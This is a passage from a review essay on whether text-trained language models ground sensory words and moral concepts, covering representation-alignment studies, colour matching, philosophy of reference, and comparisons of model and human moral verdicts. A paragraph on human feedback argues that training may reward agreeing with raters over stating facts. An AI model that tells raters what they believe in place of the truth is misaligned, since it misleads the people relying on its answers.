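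Wu and colleagues attribute the original gap to text-only training, but Lee and colleagues list GPT-4o-mini as able to process images, audio and video. Both studies used the same version of the model, yet its ratings for sight correlated .33 with people's in one and −.08 in the other. Lee and colleagues gave it the full instructions that people had received and averaged ten answers, while Wu and colleagues used a short prompt that asked for a single number. The studies also used different selections of words. A correlation that changes this much with the procedure can't be a direct measure of what the model learned in training.

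### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Measuring internal states avoids some of these problems, because the model doesn't have to produce a number. In 2021 Abdou and colleagues found that the geometry of colour words inside language models aligned with how people perceive the colours (described in Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2025, *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*). In 2024 Marjieh and colleagues tested models' answers on sensory concepts and found similar patterns of performance with and without visual training (described in Rosenberg, Stadhard and colleagues, 2026, *The Limits of Learning from Pictures and Text*).

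In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made the much broader proposal that neural networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and text are shadows of the same world, and a network that learns enough from either should recover something of that world. They argued that the more tasks a network has to handle, the fewer representations work for all of them, and that larger networks are more likely to find one that does.

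They tested this on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision model processed the pictures and a language model processed the captions. For each item, the researchers found the k other items whose internal states were most similar in each model, and calculated the share that appeared on both lists:

s<sub>i</sub> = |N<sub>picture</sub>(i) ∩ N<sub>caption</sub>(i)| / k.

With k = 10, a picture of a lighthouse would score 0.2 if two of its ten nearest neighbours were also among the ten nearest neighbours of its caption. The alignment score is the average over all items. Language models that were better at predicting text aligned more closely with vision models.

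Huh and colleagues wrote in a footnote that touch could convey the shapes in their example "but not the colors", so models that learn from different senses might never reach identical representations. This limit is familiar from sensory substitution.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues argued in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) that 1,024 items are too few to show more than coarse agreement. If a collection contains only a few cars, a car's nearest neighbour will be another car in both models. In a collection of millions, the nearest neighbour may be a car seen from the same angle in the vision model, but a caption about the same make in the language model. For one pair of models, the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision models, or of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections.

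The test gets stricter as the collection grows if it always uses the ten nearest neighbours. When Koepke and colleagues used the nearest 1% of items instead, agreement between language and vision models stayed stable. They concluded that the models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. This is a little like how blind people agree with sighted people more about different kinds of place than about different birds.

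Longer captions improved the match, but only up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words. With long captions, the correlation between a language model's and a vision model's similarity tables for a large set of photographs was only 51–58% as strong as the correlation between two vision models' tables. For photographs within a single category, the figure was 77–85%. This considerable agreement about detail is some evidence against the conclusion that the models share only coarse structure.

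In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) also found that some similarity measures give higher scores to networks with more units in each layer, even when the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances to match by luck. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling the items so that captions no longer matched their pictures, then counting only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced.

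After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of items disappeared, but the agreement about nearest neighbours remained. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed that networks converge only on which items are near each other. Koepke and colleagues replied that comparing ten neighbours out of about 1,000 items is a coarse test.

Untrained networks provide another baseline. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with one another and found that networks with random weights were more similar (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). Some of the similarity between networks must therefore come from their shared design. The trained models also reasoned differently from one another, even though their internal states were similar.

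Researchers still disagree about whether larger models will close the gap between language and vision. Koepke and colleagues found that recent language models do not continue the original trend when ranked by reasoning ability. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that the trend does continue if the captions are clean and informative, although language and vision models remain much less alike than two models of the same type. According to *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026), such studies generally don't correct for noise in their captions and pictures, so they may underestimate the agreement.

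In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) found that no linear map could align the representations of existing language and vision models. They think this mismatch comes from the data and will persist at any scale. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that the two kinds of representation approximately match after a rotation, which preserves distances. A rotation is a linear map, so the two results conflict unless they concern different aspects of the models' states.

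*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that separately trained models learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if their data depict the same world and their training pairs examples of the same state of that world. Language models are trained to predict the next token, without such pairs, which may be why their representations align only partly with those of vision models.

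### Asking a model to see

A model's internal states also depend on what it has just written. Wang and colleagues gave captions to Qwen3 models, which they describe as trained only on text, and asked the models to imagine seeing or hearing what each caption described. The models wrote roughly 100 words in response, and the researchers averaged the models' internal states over that text. They compared these averages with the internal states of a vision model given the matching pictures or an audio model given the matching recordings.

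Telling the largest model to "see" brought its states closer to the vision model's and moved them away from the audio model's. Telling it to "hear" did the opposite. Neither instruction had this effect when the researchers recorded the states before the model wrote anything.

One caption was the name of a dish, "Nasi goreng Pattaya". Without an instruction, the model wrote about where the dish is popular, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a species of lizard and a cultural centre. When told to see it, the model described fried rice, an omelette and toppings, and the neighbours included other foods.

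Wang and colleagues checked whether visual vocabulary alone could explain the change. The alignment fell when they removed the sensory words from the models' text, and also when they added random visual words to captions. So the details had to fit the scene, and the models had learned those details from text.

The instruction may work by making the model write itself a better caption. Koepke and colleagues found that richer captions improve alignment even without an instruction to imagine anything. Wang and colleagues also used only about 1,000 items in each test, so their results show better agreement about broad categories, such as food, rather than fine visual detail. When a model answered questions about pictures from captions alone, asking it to imagine seeing the pictures raised its accuracy only slightly, from 64.8% to 67.1%.

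### Answering questions about the sensory world

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, tested models' internal states as well as their answers. For the internal states, they checked whether a sensory adjective was closer to a synonym than to an antonym. Most models got between 50% and 70% right, when guessing would give 50%. Nearly all of them placed "green" closer to "red" than to "verdant", presumably because people use the two colour words in similar sentences. BERT, an older model trained only on text, had the best overall score at 72%. A version of BERT with visual training scored 64%.

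The researchers wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions, such as which fruit has the roughest skin, or whether frying fish is louder than steaming it. Four pairs of models could be compared directly because developers had built one model in each pair by training the other, a text-only model, on images. The models with visual training did better in all four pairs, but by only 2.3 percentage points on average.

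Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest overall, at 69%, compared with 86% for a small group of graduate students. It correctly answered 92% of the questions about hearing, touch, taste and smell, slightly more than the students, but only 60% of those about sight. Many of the visual questions involved mentally rotating a symbol or folding a rectangle, so they tested spatial reasoning as well as knowledge of how things look. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones reason much better.

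GPT-3.5's ratings for touch in the study by Lee and colleagues had no positive correlation with people's, but it answered 78% of the questions about the non-visual senses correctly, when guessing would give 25%. It could apparently identify pineapples as rough but couldn't sensibly rate how strongly people experience things by touch.

Training a model on one measure doesn't necessarily improve its performance on another. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on some of their questions, its accuracy on the rest rose from 58% to 79%. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the same set of questions, then asked it to rate words. Their measure of how closely its ratings of individual words matched people's stayed at 0.16, whereas fine-tuning on ratings had raised it to 0.41.

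Some knowledge seems hard to learn even from pictures and text together. Rosenberg and colleagues showed 40 new photographs of everyday places to 18 models that learn from both, and compared the models' descriptions with those of more than 2,000 people. The models named places and objects almost as well as people did, but they did worse when asked what someone could do there, where a person might sit, or how to guide a blind person through the scene. Newer models did no better on these questions than older ones, and neither different prompts nor explicit spatial information removed the gap.

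The score measured how closely a model's descriptions resembled people's, so a model could lose points for sensible directions that nobody else had thought of. But Rosenberg and colleagues found that the models differed from people in more than style, which fits the weak motor ratings in the study by Xu and colleagues. Rosenberg's team searched collections of image captions and found few that mentioned what a viewer could do in the scene. Caption writers can assume that readers know what a chair is for.

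## Whether structure can fix what words are about

A text-trained model can recover much of the pattern of similarities among colours, animals and foods, but this doesn't settle whether its word "lemon" refers to lemons. Researchers can approach this question by giving such a model the nearest thing to a sensory substitution device and seeing how much has to change before it can describe a picture.

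### Giving pictures to a model that has only read

In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022), Merullo, Castricato and colleagues connected an image encoder, which turns pictures into numbers, to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights that had learned only from text. They kept the weights of both networks fixed and trained only the link between them.

GPT-J turns each token it reads into a list of 4,096 numbers. CLIP, one of the encoders, describes a picture with 144 lists of 3,072 numbers, one for each cell of a 12-by-12 grid. The link converts each of CLIP's lists, x, into a list z of the length that GPT-J expects:

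z = Wx.

W is a table of 4,096 by 3,072 numbers, about 12.6 million in all. GPT-J takes in the 144 converted lists as if they were tokens, then continues with text. The researchers trained W on about three million captioned pictures so that GPT-J gave the words of each caption a higher probability.

This kind of conversion, called a linear map, can stretch, rotate and recombine its input, but it can't compute complicated new features. If GPT-J can describe a picture from the converted numbers, the encoder's numbers must already be arranged in a way that fits GPT-J's own fairly well.

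The researchers compared encoders trained on different data. They checked whether GPT-J's captions named the right animal in 37,000 pictures of 50 kinds of animal, and whether GPT-J could answer questions about other pictures after four worked examples.

| Image encoder | What it had learned from | Named the right animal | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Pictures with captions | 59% | 40.3% |
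| NF-ResNet | Pictures with category labels | 43% | 39.2% |
| BEIT | Pictures alone | 13% | 31.7% |
| Untrained network | Nothing | 0.4% | 37.4% |
| No picture | – | – | 37.0% |

BEIT is the most informative case, because it had learned without any words. With BEIT's features, GPT-J usually named the wrong animal, but its wrong answers were on average about as closely related to the right animal as its wrong answers with CLIP's features. BEIT's features seem to have conveyed, for example, that an animal was small and furry, but not that it was a squirrel. When BEIT was trained further on labelled pictures, GPT-J's captions were nearly as good as with CLIP. So some of the fit between pictures and words came from the image encoder having already learned from words.

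The questions are a less sensitive test, since GPT-J, given worked examples, got 37% right without a picture, and BEIT's features made its answers worse. Without the examples, CLIP's features helped more, raising the score from 20.6% to 33.3%.

The map contains little knowledge of pictures, since the same training with an untrained encoder produced almost no correct names. It links picture features to words, and it learned those links from captions that people had attached to particular pictures. Users of The vOICe learn a fixed code, whereas here GPT-J stays fixed and training adjusts the code until GPT-J can use it. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-J's knowledge has a structure that pictures can fit into. It doesn't show that GPT-J's word "squirrel" was about squirrels before anyone supplied the captions.

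Later systems kept the same arrangement and still relied on captions for the correspondence between pictures and text. *Grounding Language Models to Images for Multimodal Inputs and Outputs* (2023) adds a map from text back to pictures, and *Bridging Vision and Language Spaces with Assignment Prediction* (2024) adds another training task.

### Matching with no pairs

If structure could fix what words are about, we should be able to match words to things without captions. Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, tried something close to this with 93 colours. They used ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision, who judged on a scale from 0 to 7 how different the two colours in a pair looked. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the same pairs, identifying each colour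 by its hex code, a six-character code for the amounts of red, green and blue light on a screen.

This gave a table of differences for people, D, and one for each model, D′. A program then looked for the matching between the two sets of colours that made the tables agree best. It minimised

Σ (D<sub>ij</sub> − D′<sub>kl</sub>)² Γ<sub>ik</sub> Γ<sub>jl</sub>,

where the sum runs over all i, j, k and l, and Γ<sub>ik</sub> is the weight of the match between colour i in one table and colour k in the other. If i goes with k and j goes with l, the cost is low when i and j are as far apart as k and l. The program had no information about which colour was which. The researchers ran it 500 times, kept the solution with the lowest cost, and only then used the colours' identities to count the correct matches. Guessing would get about 1% right.

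| Compared with people's ratings | Correlation, with colours already paired | Correct matches from structure alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | .77 | 91.4% |
| LAB, a standard formula for how different colours look | .71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | .62 | 11.8% |
| RGB, the distance between amounts of red, green and blue | .60 | 5.4% |

LAB did almost as well as GPT-4 on correlation but far worse on matching. GPT-3.5's result was better than its score suggests, because many of its wrong matches were between similar colours. GPT-4 can't simply have been comparing the numbers in the hex codes, since RGB does that and failed.

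The result still doesn't show what words alone can do, since GPT-4 may have learned from pictures too. A hex code is also much more exact than a word like "red", almost like an instrument reading, and web pages are full of such codes next to colour names.

The researchers also had ratings from 257 people with red-green colour blindness. Only 7.5% of their colours matched those of people with typical vision. Yet when a colour-blind person asks who owns the red car, they mean the same colour as everyone else, even if they have trouble picking it out. Colour-blind people and others therefore refer to the same colours despite the difference in structure, just as the child and the surgeon both refer to burns.

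In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) matched the internal states of networks rather than ratings. A text encoder turns a passage into a list of numbers called an embedding, and passages with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Different encoders produce incompatible embeddings. The researchers' method, vec2vec, learned to translate between two encoders using a million embeddings from each. These came from different passages, so the training data never included the same passage encoded by both.

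Training pushed the translations to meet several conditions. A second network, trained to tell translated embeddings from real ones, should be unable to tell them apart. Translating an embedding into the other encoder's space and back should return the original, and passages that were close together should stay close together. The method failed completely when the researchers removed either of the last two conditions.

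They tested it on new passages by checking whether each translation was closer to the correct embedding than to any of the other 8,191 in a batch. It was, between 82% and 100% of the time, depending on the pair of encoders. But the method had clear limits:

- On medical records, accuracy ranged from 100% for some closely related encoders to 1% for some unrelated ones.
- When one of the encoders was CLIP's, accuracy ranged from near zero to 72%.
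- In a test of reliability, 14 of 15 training runs reached 80% accuracy for related encoders, but only three of 15 did for unrelated ones. The main results come from the best of several runs.
- When one encoder supplied only 10,000 embeddings, accuracy for one pair fell to 1%. With 50,000 it was 81%.

Except for CLIP, these encoders had learned from text, so the method mostly matched words with words. In one test with pictures, Jha and colleagues translated a text-only encoder's caption embeddings into CLIP's space and searched for the right picture among 5,000. The right picture was in the top 16 for 23% of captions, compared with 75% for CLIP's own caption embeddings and 0.3% for guessing. The translation was learned without paired examples, but CLIP itself had learned from captioned pictures, so the link between words and pictures still came from people who had paired them.

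### Which end is which

Better programs might match more spaces, but no program can find a difference that the structure doesn't contain. Suppose a model has learned from text how similar four temperature words are, and someone has separately rated how similar four baths feel. The labels have been lost, and the task is to match words with baths. Both tables contain the same invented numbers:

| | Hot | Warm | Cool | Cold |
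|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Warm | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Cool | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Cold | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |

The correct matching fits perfectly, but so does the reverse, which pairs "hot" with the cold bath, "warm" with the cool one, "cool" with the warm one and "cold" with the hot one. The similarity between "hot" and "warm" is 0.8, and so is the similarity between the cold bath and the cool one. "Hot" and "cool" are at 0.5, as are the cold bath and the warm one, and the other pairs also agree. Of the 24 possible matchings, only these two fit, and they fit equally well, so the structure shows that "hot" and "cold" are at opposite ends but not which end is which.

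A fifth item can break the tie. Add the word "ice" to one table and a block of ice to the other:

| | Hot | Warm | Cool | Cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

In the reversed matching, "ice" and "cold" would correspond to the block of ice and the hot bath, so 0.9 would have to equal 0.1. Only the correct matching of all five items now fits. A fifth word exactly one step beyond "hot" would not rule out the reversal, because it would make a longer line that could also be reversed.

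A real vocabulary has thousands of words with irregular relations, so perfect symmetries are probably rare. Near-symmetries can still cause errors when the numbers are imprecise. They may be one reason LAB's correlation of .71 wasn't enough for the program to match its colours, since a colour circle looks similar after a slight turn.

Breaking the symmetry required a table for the baths and the ice as well as one for the words. Kawakita and colleagues had a second table because people had looked at the colours. A text-trained model has only the words. Even if its structure has no symmetry, something still has to determine that the structure should be matched with temperatures.

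The mathematician Max Newman showed how serious this problem is in 1928, when he criticised Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman argued that if any relation counts, any collection with enough members has any structure you like. You could call five coins "hot", "warm", "cool", "cold" and "ice", and define how "similar" they are by copying the numbers from the tables. The coins would then have exactly the same structure as the words, so to say that something in the world has that structure is to say little more than that the world contains five things.

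*The Vector Grounding Problem* cites Newman among those who have shown that a match in structure alone can't establish reference. It allows a possible exception for words such as "and" and "or", whose meaning may consist entirely in their role in reasoning.

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), the philosopher Hilary Putnam extended the problem to every true sentence of a language. He takes any way π of swapping things around and reinterprets the language so that a name that referred to x refers to π(x), and a description that was true of x is true of π(x). Every sentence keeps its truth value. If π swaps Paris and Cairo, "Paris" now refers to Cairo, and "is in France" applies to Cairo, Lyon and Lille, but not to Paris. "Paris is in France" is still true, although it is about Cairo.

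Adding a fifth word does not answer Putnam's argument. Adding "ice" settled which words matched which things because the relation between the things, how similar they feel, stayed the same. Putnam's swap changes the relations along with the things, so any true sentence we add stays true after the swap.

One might reply that "Paris" refers to Paris because the city, and not Cairo, led people to use the name. Putnam answered that this explanation is just another sentence, open to reinterpretation like the rest. The philosopher David Lewis objected that the connection itself fixes what the name refers to, whether or not anyone describes it. Lewis seems right, because a causal connection between a city and a name doesn't depend on how people interpret the word "cause". But if he is right, relations among words are not enough to fix what the words refer to. A model's words can be about things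 only if they also have some connection to those things, and theories of reference for language models differ over whether text provides one.

### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that structure does not fix what words are about. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) gives their definition of meaning as M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs that each match an expression in E with a communicative intent in I. A system that learns only from text receives the expressions without the intents, so in their view it can't learn the pairs.

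Bender and Koller illustrated this with two people stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages. It then cuts the cable and answers one of them in the other's place. Guerzhoy (2024) explains in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* that they thought more complicated questions would expose the octopus's shallow understanding. For example, it would be asked how to build a coconut catapult, though it has never encountered a coconut.

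*The Vector Grounding Problem* points out that language models now often give plausible answers to questions like that. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) objects that the octopus had unusually little to learn from, and asks what would happen if it had also tapped a transatlantic internet cable for 20 years. These replies undermine the prediction that the octopus would be caught, but not the claim that it wouldn't know what its words mean.

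A different objection to that claim is that text contains a lot of evidence about intents, because people explain what they meant, misunderstand each other and correct the mistake. To predict the next line of such an exchange well, a model may have to represent what the speaker was trying to do. Bender and Koller can reply that the model would still be representing only how expressions relate to one another, but their conclusion then depends heavily on how they defined meaning.

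*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) offers another answer to the octopus argument. It argues that the structure shared by separately trained networks shows that text can encode "implicit grounding" without explicit experience of the world. But the four baths show that two systems could share a structure perfectly while one had hot and cold reversed.

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, give a more exact argument for a limit on text. They treat the speaker's intended meaning M, the utterance U and the context C as random variables. H(M | U) measures how uncertain the meaning remains for someone who has only the utterance, and it has two parts:

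H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains even in context, and the other is what the context adds. If there is a finite number |M| of possible meanings, the probability p of recovering the right one from the utterance satisfies

p ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(p)] / log(|M| − 1),

where H₂(p) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p. However much text a system has learned from, it can't exceed this limit.

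One of Cheng and Cotterell's tests used about 905,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers often leave out a pronoun when the situation makes it clear, so "have chewing gum?" can mean "do you have chewing gum?" Speakers had done this in a fifth of the lines, and the task was to recover the pronoun from a model's internal states. Cheng and Cotterell calculated that the highest possible score was about 93%. Copying the pronoun when it was there and otherwise guessing "I" scored 85%, and the models barely improved on that. In another test, speakers described one of three colours to a partner, with phrases such as "darkish red". Even the best possible system could have estimated the intended colour to within a set distance only 70% of the time, because the phrase depended on which other colours were present.

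These limits apply to people too. A fluent Mandarin speaker who reads a single subtitle without the film can't tell who has the chewing gum either, but still knows what "chewing gum" refers to. Failing to recover everything a speaker meant on one occasion doesn't rule out knowing what the words are about. Models are also usually given the text around an utterance, which supplies some of the missing context. Cheng and Cotterell leave the effect of adding context to future work.

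### Language as a model of the world or a signal from it

Some researchers think that text contains far more information about the world than the octopus story suggests. *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* (Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten, 2026) argues that a powerful enough learner acquires a compressed model of the world by predicting text. Generations of speakers have worked out which distinctions are useful and named them. For example, few people could invent number words alone, but anyone who learns a language with number words also learns to represent exact quantities. To predict text about recipes, feelings and experiments, a model has to recover much of what produced the text, which the paper describes as "the world through human eyes".

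Xie and Alanwar also regard language as compression but draw a different conclusion. A photograph of a car takes a few hundred thousand bytes, while the word "car" takes three. The word works because speaker and listener both know what cars look like, so it functions like an entry number in a shared codebook. On this view, text contains the entry numbers and the relations among them, but the senses have to supply the content. A model trained on text could learn everything about how the entries relate and still have to infer the content of each entry from its neighbours.

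This is a strong objection to the claim that text gives a model everything words convey to people, but a weaker one about reference, because people's codebooks differ too. Xie and Alanwar cite a study that found between five and 13 measurably different meanings among 100 people for common nouns such as "penguin". Those people were presumably all talking about penguins. If reference survives such differences, it can't depend on having the right content.

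In *Experience Grounds Language*, Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) hold that utterances get their meaning from shared experience of the world, so a codebook is not enough. One of their examples is whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. Someone who has handled all three knows that an orange resembles a baseball in texture and weight, but has a peel and can be eaten, like a banana. Bisk and colleagues thought that a learner with only text would miss this. However, they explain it in writing, so a model could learn it by reading their paper. People may have first learned this through experience, without that experience being necessary for everyone who learns it from them.

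Yetman (2025), in *Text as a source of perceptual signal*, goes further and compares text to light, pressure waves and airborne chemicals, which carry information about the world to creatures with the right receptors. Yetman argues that text written by people also carries enough information to do this, and that recent language models are suitable receivers. This would mean that the models' symbols can be grounded without pictures or sound, though Yetman doesn't think it makes the models perceivers.

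A page of weather reports depends on the weather, as a thermometer reading does, but it also depends on what the writers choose to mention and whether they tell the truth. There is a lot of detailed, consistent text about dragons, though no light has ever reflected off one. A model can learn from other text that dragons aren't real, as children do, but it then relies on what writers say about one another's reliability, which is more like learning from testimony than like seeing.

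### Words with a history

People also refer to many things that they know only from testimony. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) base their argument on this in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* They imagine a logic student, Luke, who has read just one sentence about the mathematician Peano. It says that Peano proved arithmetic to be incomplete, but in fact Gödel did. Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, and some ants happen to trace the same words in the sand. The ants' trail isn't about anyone, but Luke has made a false statement about Peano, even though the one thing he believes about Peano is true only of Gödel.

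Luke manages this because he belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back through a chain of speakers to Peano himself. In the same way, people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms with "elm", since they rely on others who can. In his best-known example, Putnam imagined a planet exactly like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a chemical called XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone there had studied chemistry, its inhabitants would have written the same things about "water" as people on Earth, but they would have been writing about XYZ. Identical texts can therefore refer to different things, depending on where they came from.

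Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a model's text is more than form because it has a history. If the model counts as part of a language community, its "Peano" refers to Peano even though it has no experience of him. This would also solve the problem of the four baths. The people who wrote the training text used "hot" for hot things, so the model's "hot" would refer to hot things too, even if its table of similarities were reversible.

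They don't claim to have proved that a model belongs to such a community, and they think the answer may depend on intention. Luke implicitly intends to use the name as others do, while the ants intend nothing. It is an open question whether a language model has even that minimal intention. They warn against demanding more of models than of small children, who refer to things without any idea of what a language community is.

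Mandelkern and Linzen's conclusion may also be weaker than a defender of language models wants. They ask whether a model's words refer, and set aside whether the model itself does. A printed encyclopedia can contain words that refer to Peano without itself referring to him. Their argument is convincing against the claim that text has no connection to the world, but it doesn't show that a model uses that connection, or that it does more than pass on words that were already about something.

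Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière address this gap in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They agree that a chain of testimony can connect a model to the world. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think about it because others have. But connection isn't enough, because smoke is connected to fire without representing it. A representation must also be capable of being wrong, which requires a function it can fail to perform. Cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges because evolution selected them for it, so a cell that responds when there is no edge misrepresents the scene.

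They think that training a model to predict the next token gives it the wrong sort of function, since success depends only on which token came next. Training on human feedback can give it a better one. If people reward answers for being true, the model acquires the function of producing true statements, and it misrepresents the world when it produces a false one. They also suggest that a prompt can briefly create such a function by setting a task with correct answers, such as converting colour names into amounts of red, green and blue.

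On this account, images are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of recordings of everything millions of people see, hear and do throughout their lives. Its words would have rich links to sights and movements, but those links would still join one set of recorded data to another. Similarly, the map that Merullo and colleagues trained connects "squirrel" to numbers from an image encoder, and something else must explain why those numbers are about squirrels.

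Coelho Mollo and Millière's appeal to human feedback has a weakness. Raters can reward only what seems true to them. If everyone who rates a model's answers shares a mistake about lemons, training will reward the model for repeating it. Training might therefore select for agreeing with raters rather than stating facts. Both functions would produce the same answers wherever the raters are right, so we can't tell from those cases which one the model has. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that children learn words from adults who make mistakes, and the children's words still refer. But a child can also bite into a lemon and find that the adults were wrong. Automatic checks on code do something similar for a model, but most sentences about lemons have no such check, so their reward still depends on what a rater thinks.

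## Whether models mean what people mean by values and harms

People can taste a lemon to find out whether it is sour, but no such test would settle whether a joke was cruel or a punishment fair. People argue about cruelty and fairness by accusing each other, making excuses, comparing cases and giving reasons, and they do much of this in writing. Text may therefore teach a model more about values than about how things look or taste.

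### What text records about values

Text contains many moral acts themselves, such as insults, promises, threats and lies, whereas it can only describe a sour taste. It also contains what people said when someone broke a promise or exposed a lie. Writers have more reason to be explicit about values than about colours. They seldom mention that elephants are grey, but they do explain why a landlord or a government behaved badly, because somebody denies it. Locke thought words could teach someone what "adultery" means, even though he thought they could never teach a blind man what "scarlet" means.

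However, text contains only what people say about values, and it is a biased sample. People rarely write about the times they didn't harm anyone. Babies and animals can suffer a great deal and leave no written record, while people who mistreat others sometimes write whole books defending themselves. Reading about a burn also doesn't hurt. People who have never felt pain can still draw on other distress of their own, but a text-trained model has no known distress to draw on.

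If text conveys values well, models should reach much the same moral verdicts as people. Even then, a model's reasons for its verdicts, or how it uses those verdicts, could still be a problem.

### Same verdicts, different reasons

Early studies tested whether models could predict people's moral judgments. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes ETHICS, a 2020 collection of moral scenarios on which GPT-3 and BERT-based models showed some promise. It also describes Delphi, a model trained on 1.75 million human judgments, most of them from educated crowd workers in the United States. Delphi therefore mainly learned that group's views.

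Later studies often reported high correlations, but a correlation shows only that two sets of ratings follow the same pattern. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) cites an earlier study by Grizzard and colleagues. In that study, the average ratings from people and a model were almost perfectly correlated, but the model's ratings differed from people's on most scenarios and covered a much narrower range.

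Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, used a more demanding test that required reasons as well as verdicts. They gave 500 scenarios from ETHICS to seven models and to people, with three people judging each scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority human verdict 88% to 89% of the time.

For everyday wrongs, participants could choose several of ten principles, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth and keeping promises. The researchers measured the overlap between two sets of choices, A and B, as

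J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

If a person chooses harm and promises while a model chooses harm and respect, they share one of the three principles chosen, so the overlap is 0.33. For questions with a single answer, the researchers counted how often two answers matched.

| Reasons compared | Between people | Between the three leading models | Between people and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles behind everyday wrongs | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
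| Principles behind judgments of excuses | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| Main problem with an excuse | 63% | 77% | 54% |
| Grounds for a claim about justice | 73% | 76% | 65% |

The leading models were more alike than people were. People agreed with models less than with one another, but the difference was not large. The principles each group relied on are better evidence that models weigh reasons differently. When judging excuses, people appealed to promise-keeping more than to any other principle, while models appealed to it much less and to harm, respect and justice more.

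In one scenario, a driver refuses to pay at a toll booth because the car is stolen. Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model chose "morally wrong". Machidon and colleagues think the models responded to the theft rather than to how the excuse related to the duty. The models might also have interpreted the answer options differently, since stealing a car is wrong and the study used only one set of instructions.

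In another scenario, someone who sold a customer a nice truck claims to deserve a good word from him. All three people found this reasonable, but the leading models did not. There were only five annotators, all from a broadly Central European background, so a different group might well have agreed with the models.

Wu and Dreher asked about motives as well as verdicts. In their scenario, a physician discovers fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Five models and two groups of people rated the physician's character and motives from 1 to 6. The table shows how the average rating changed when the physician reported the fraud instead of staying silent. The human ratings in it come from the smaller group, which had 125 people.

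| Rating | People | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Good moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Sense of duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wish to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Wish to harm a colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People thought better of a physician who reported the fraud, but they also suspected some hostility and did not rate the physician's wish to help any higher, whereas every model did. So the models learned that people approve of whistleblowers, but not that they have mixed feelings about them. Wu and Dreher leave the cause open. People may express those feelings more in gossip than in print, or training on human feedback may have made the models' judgments more charitable.

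The scenario also provides some evidence about action and omission, because the silent physician does wrong by doing nothing. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-120b rated silence and reporting further apart than people did, with gaps nearly twice as large or more. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, rated silence and going to a newspaper almost equally. The models therefore don't share a bias about omissions here. Because this physician's silence also protects a fraud, a cleaner test would compare causing a harm with allowing the same harm.

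Agreement also depends on which people researchers choose for comparison. The Moral Machine study asked people in 230 countries and territories whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that larger models' preferences are close to the overall human pattern but far more extreme, so the models almost always choose an option that people only lean towards. Models' judgments also change with the language of the question, and they match some languages' speakers well and others poorly. People disagree, so no model could match everyone, but a poor match with one language's speakers suggests that the training text or feedback represented them badly.

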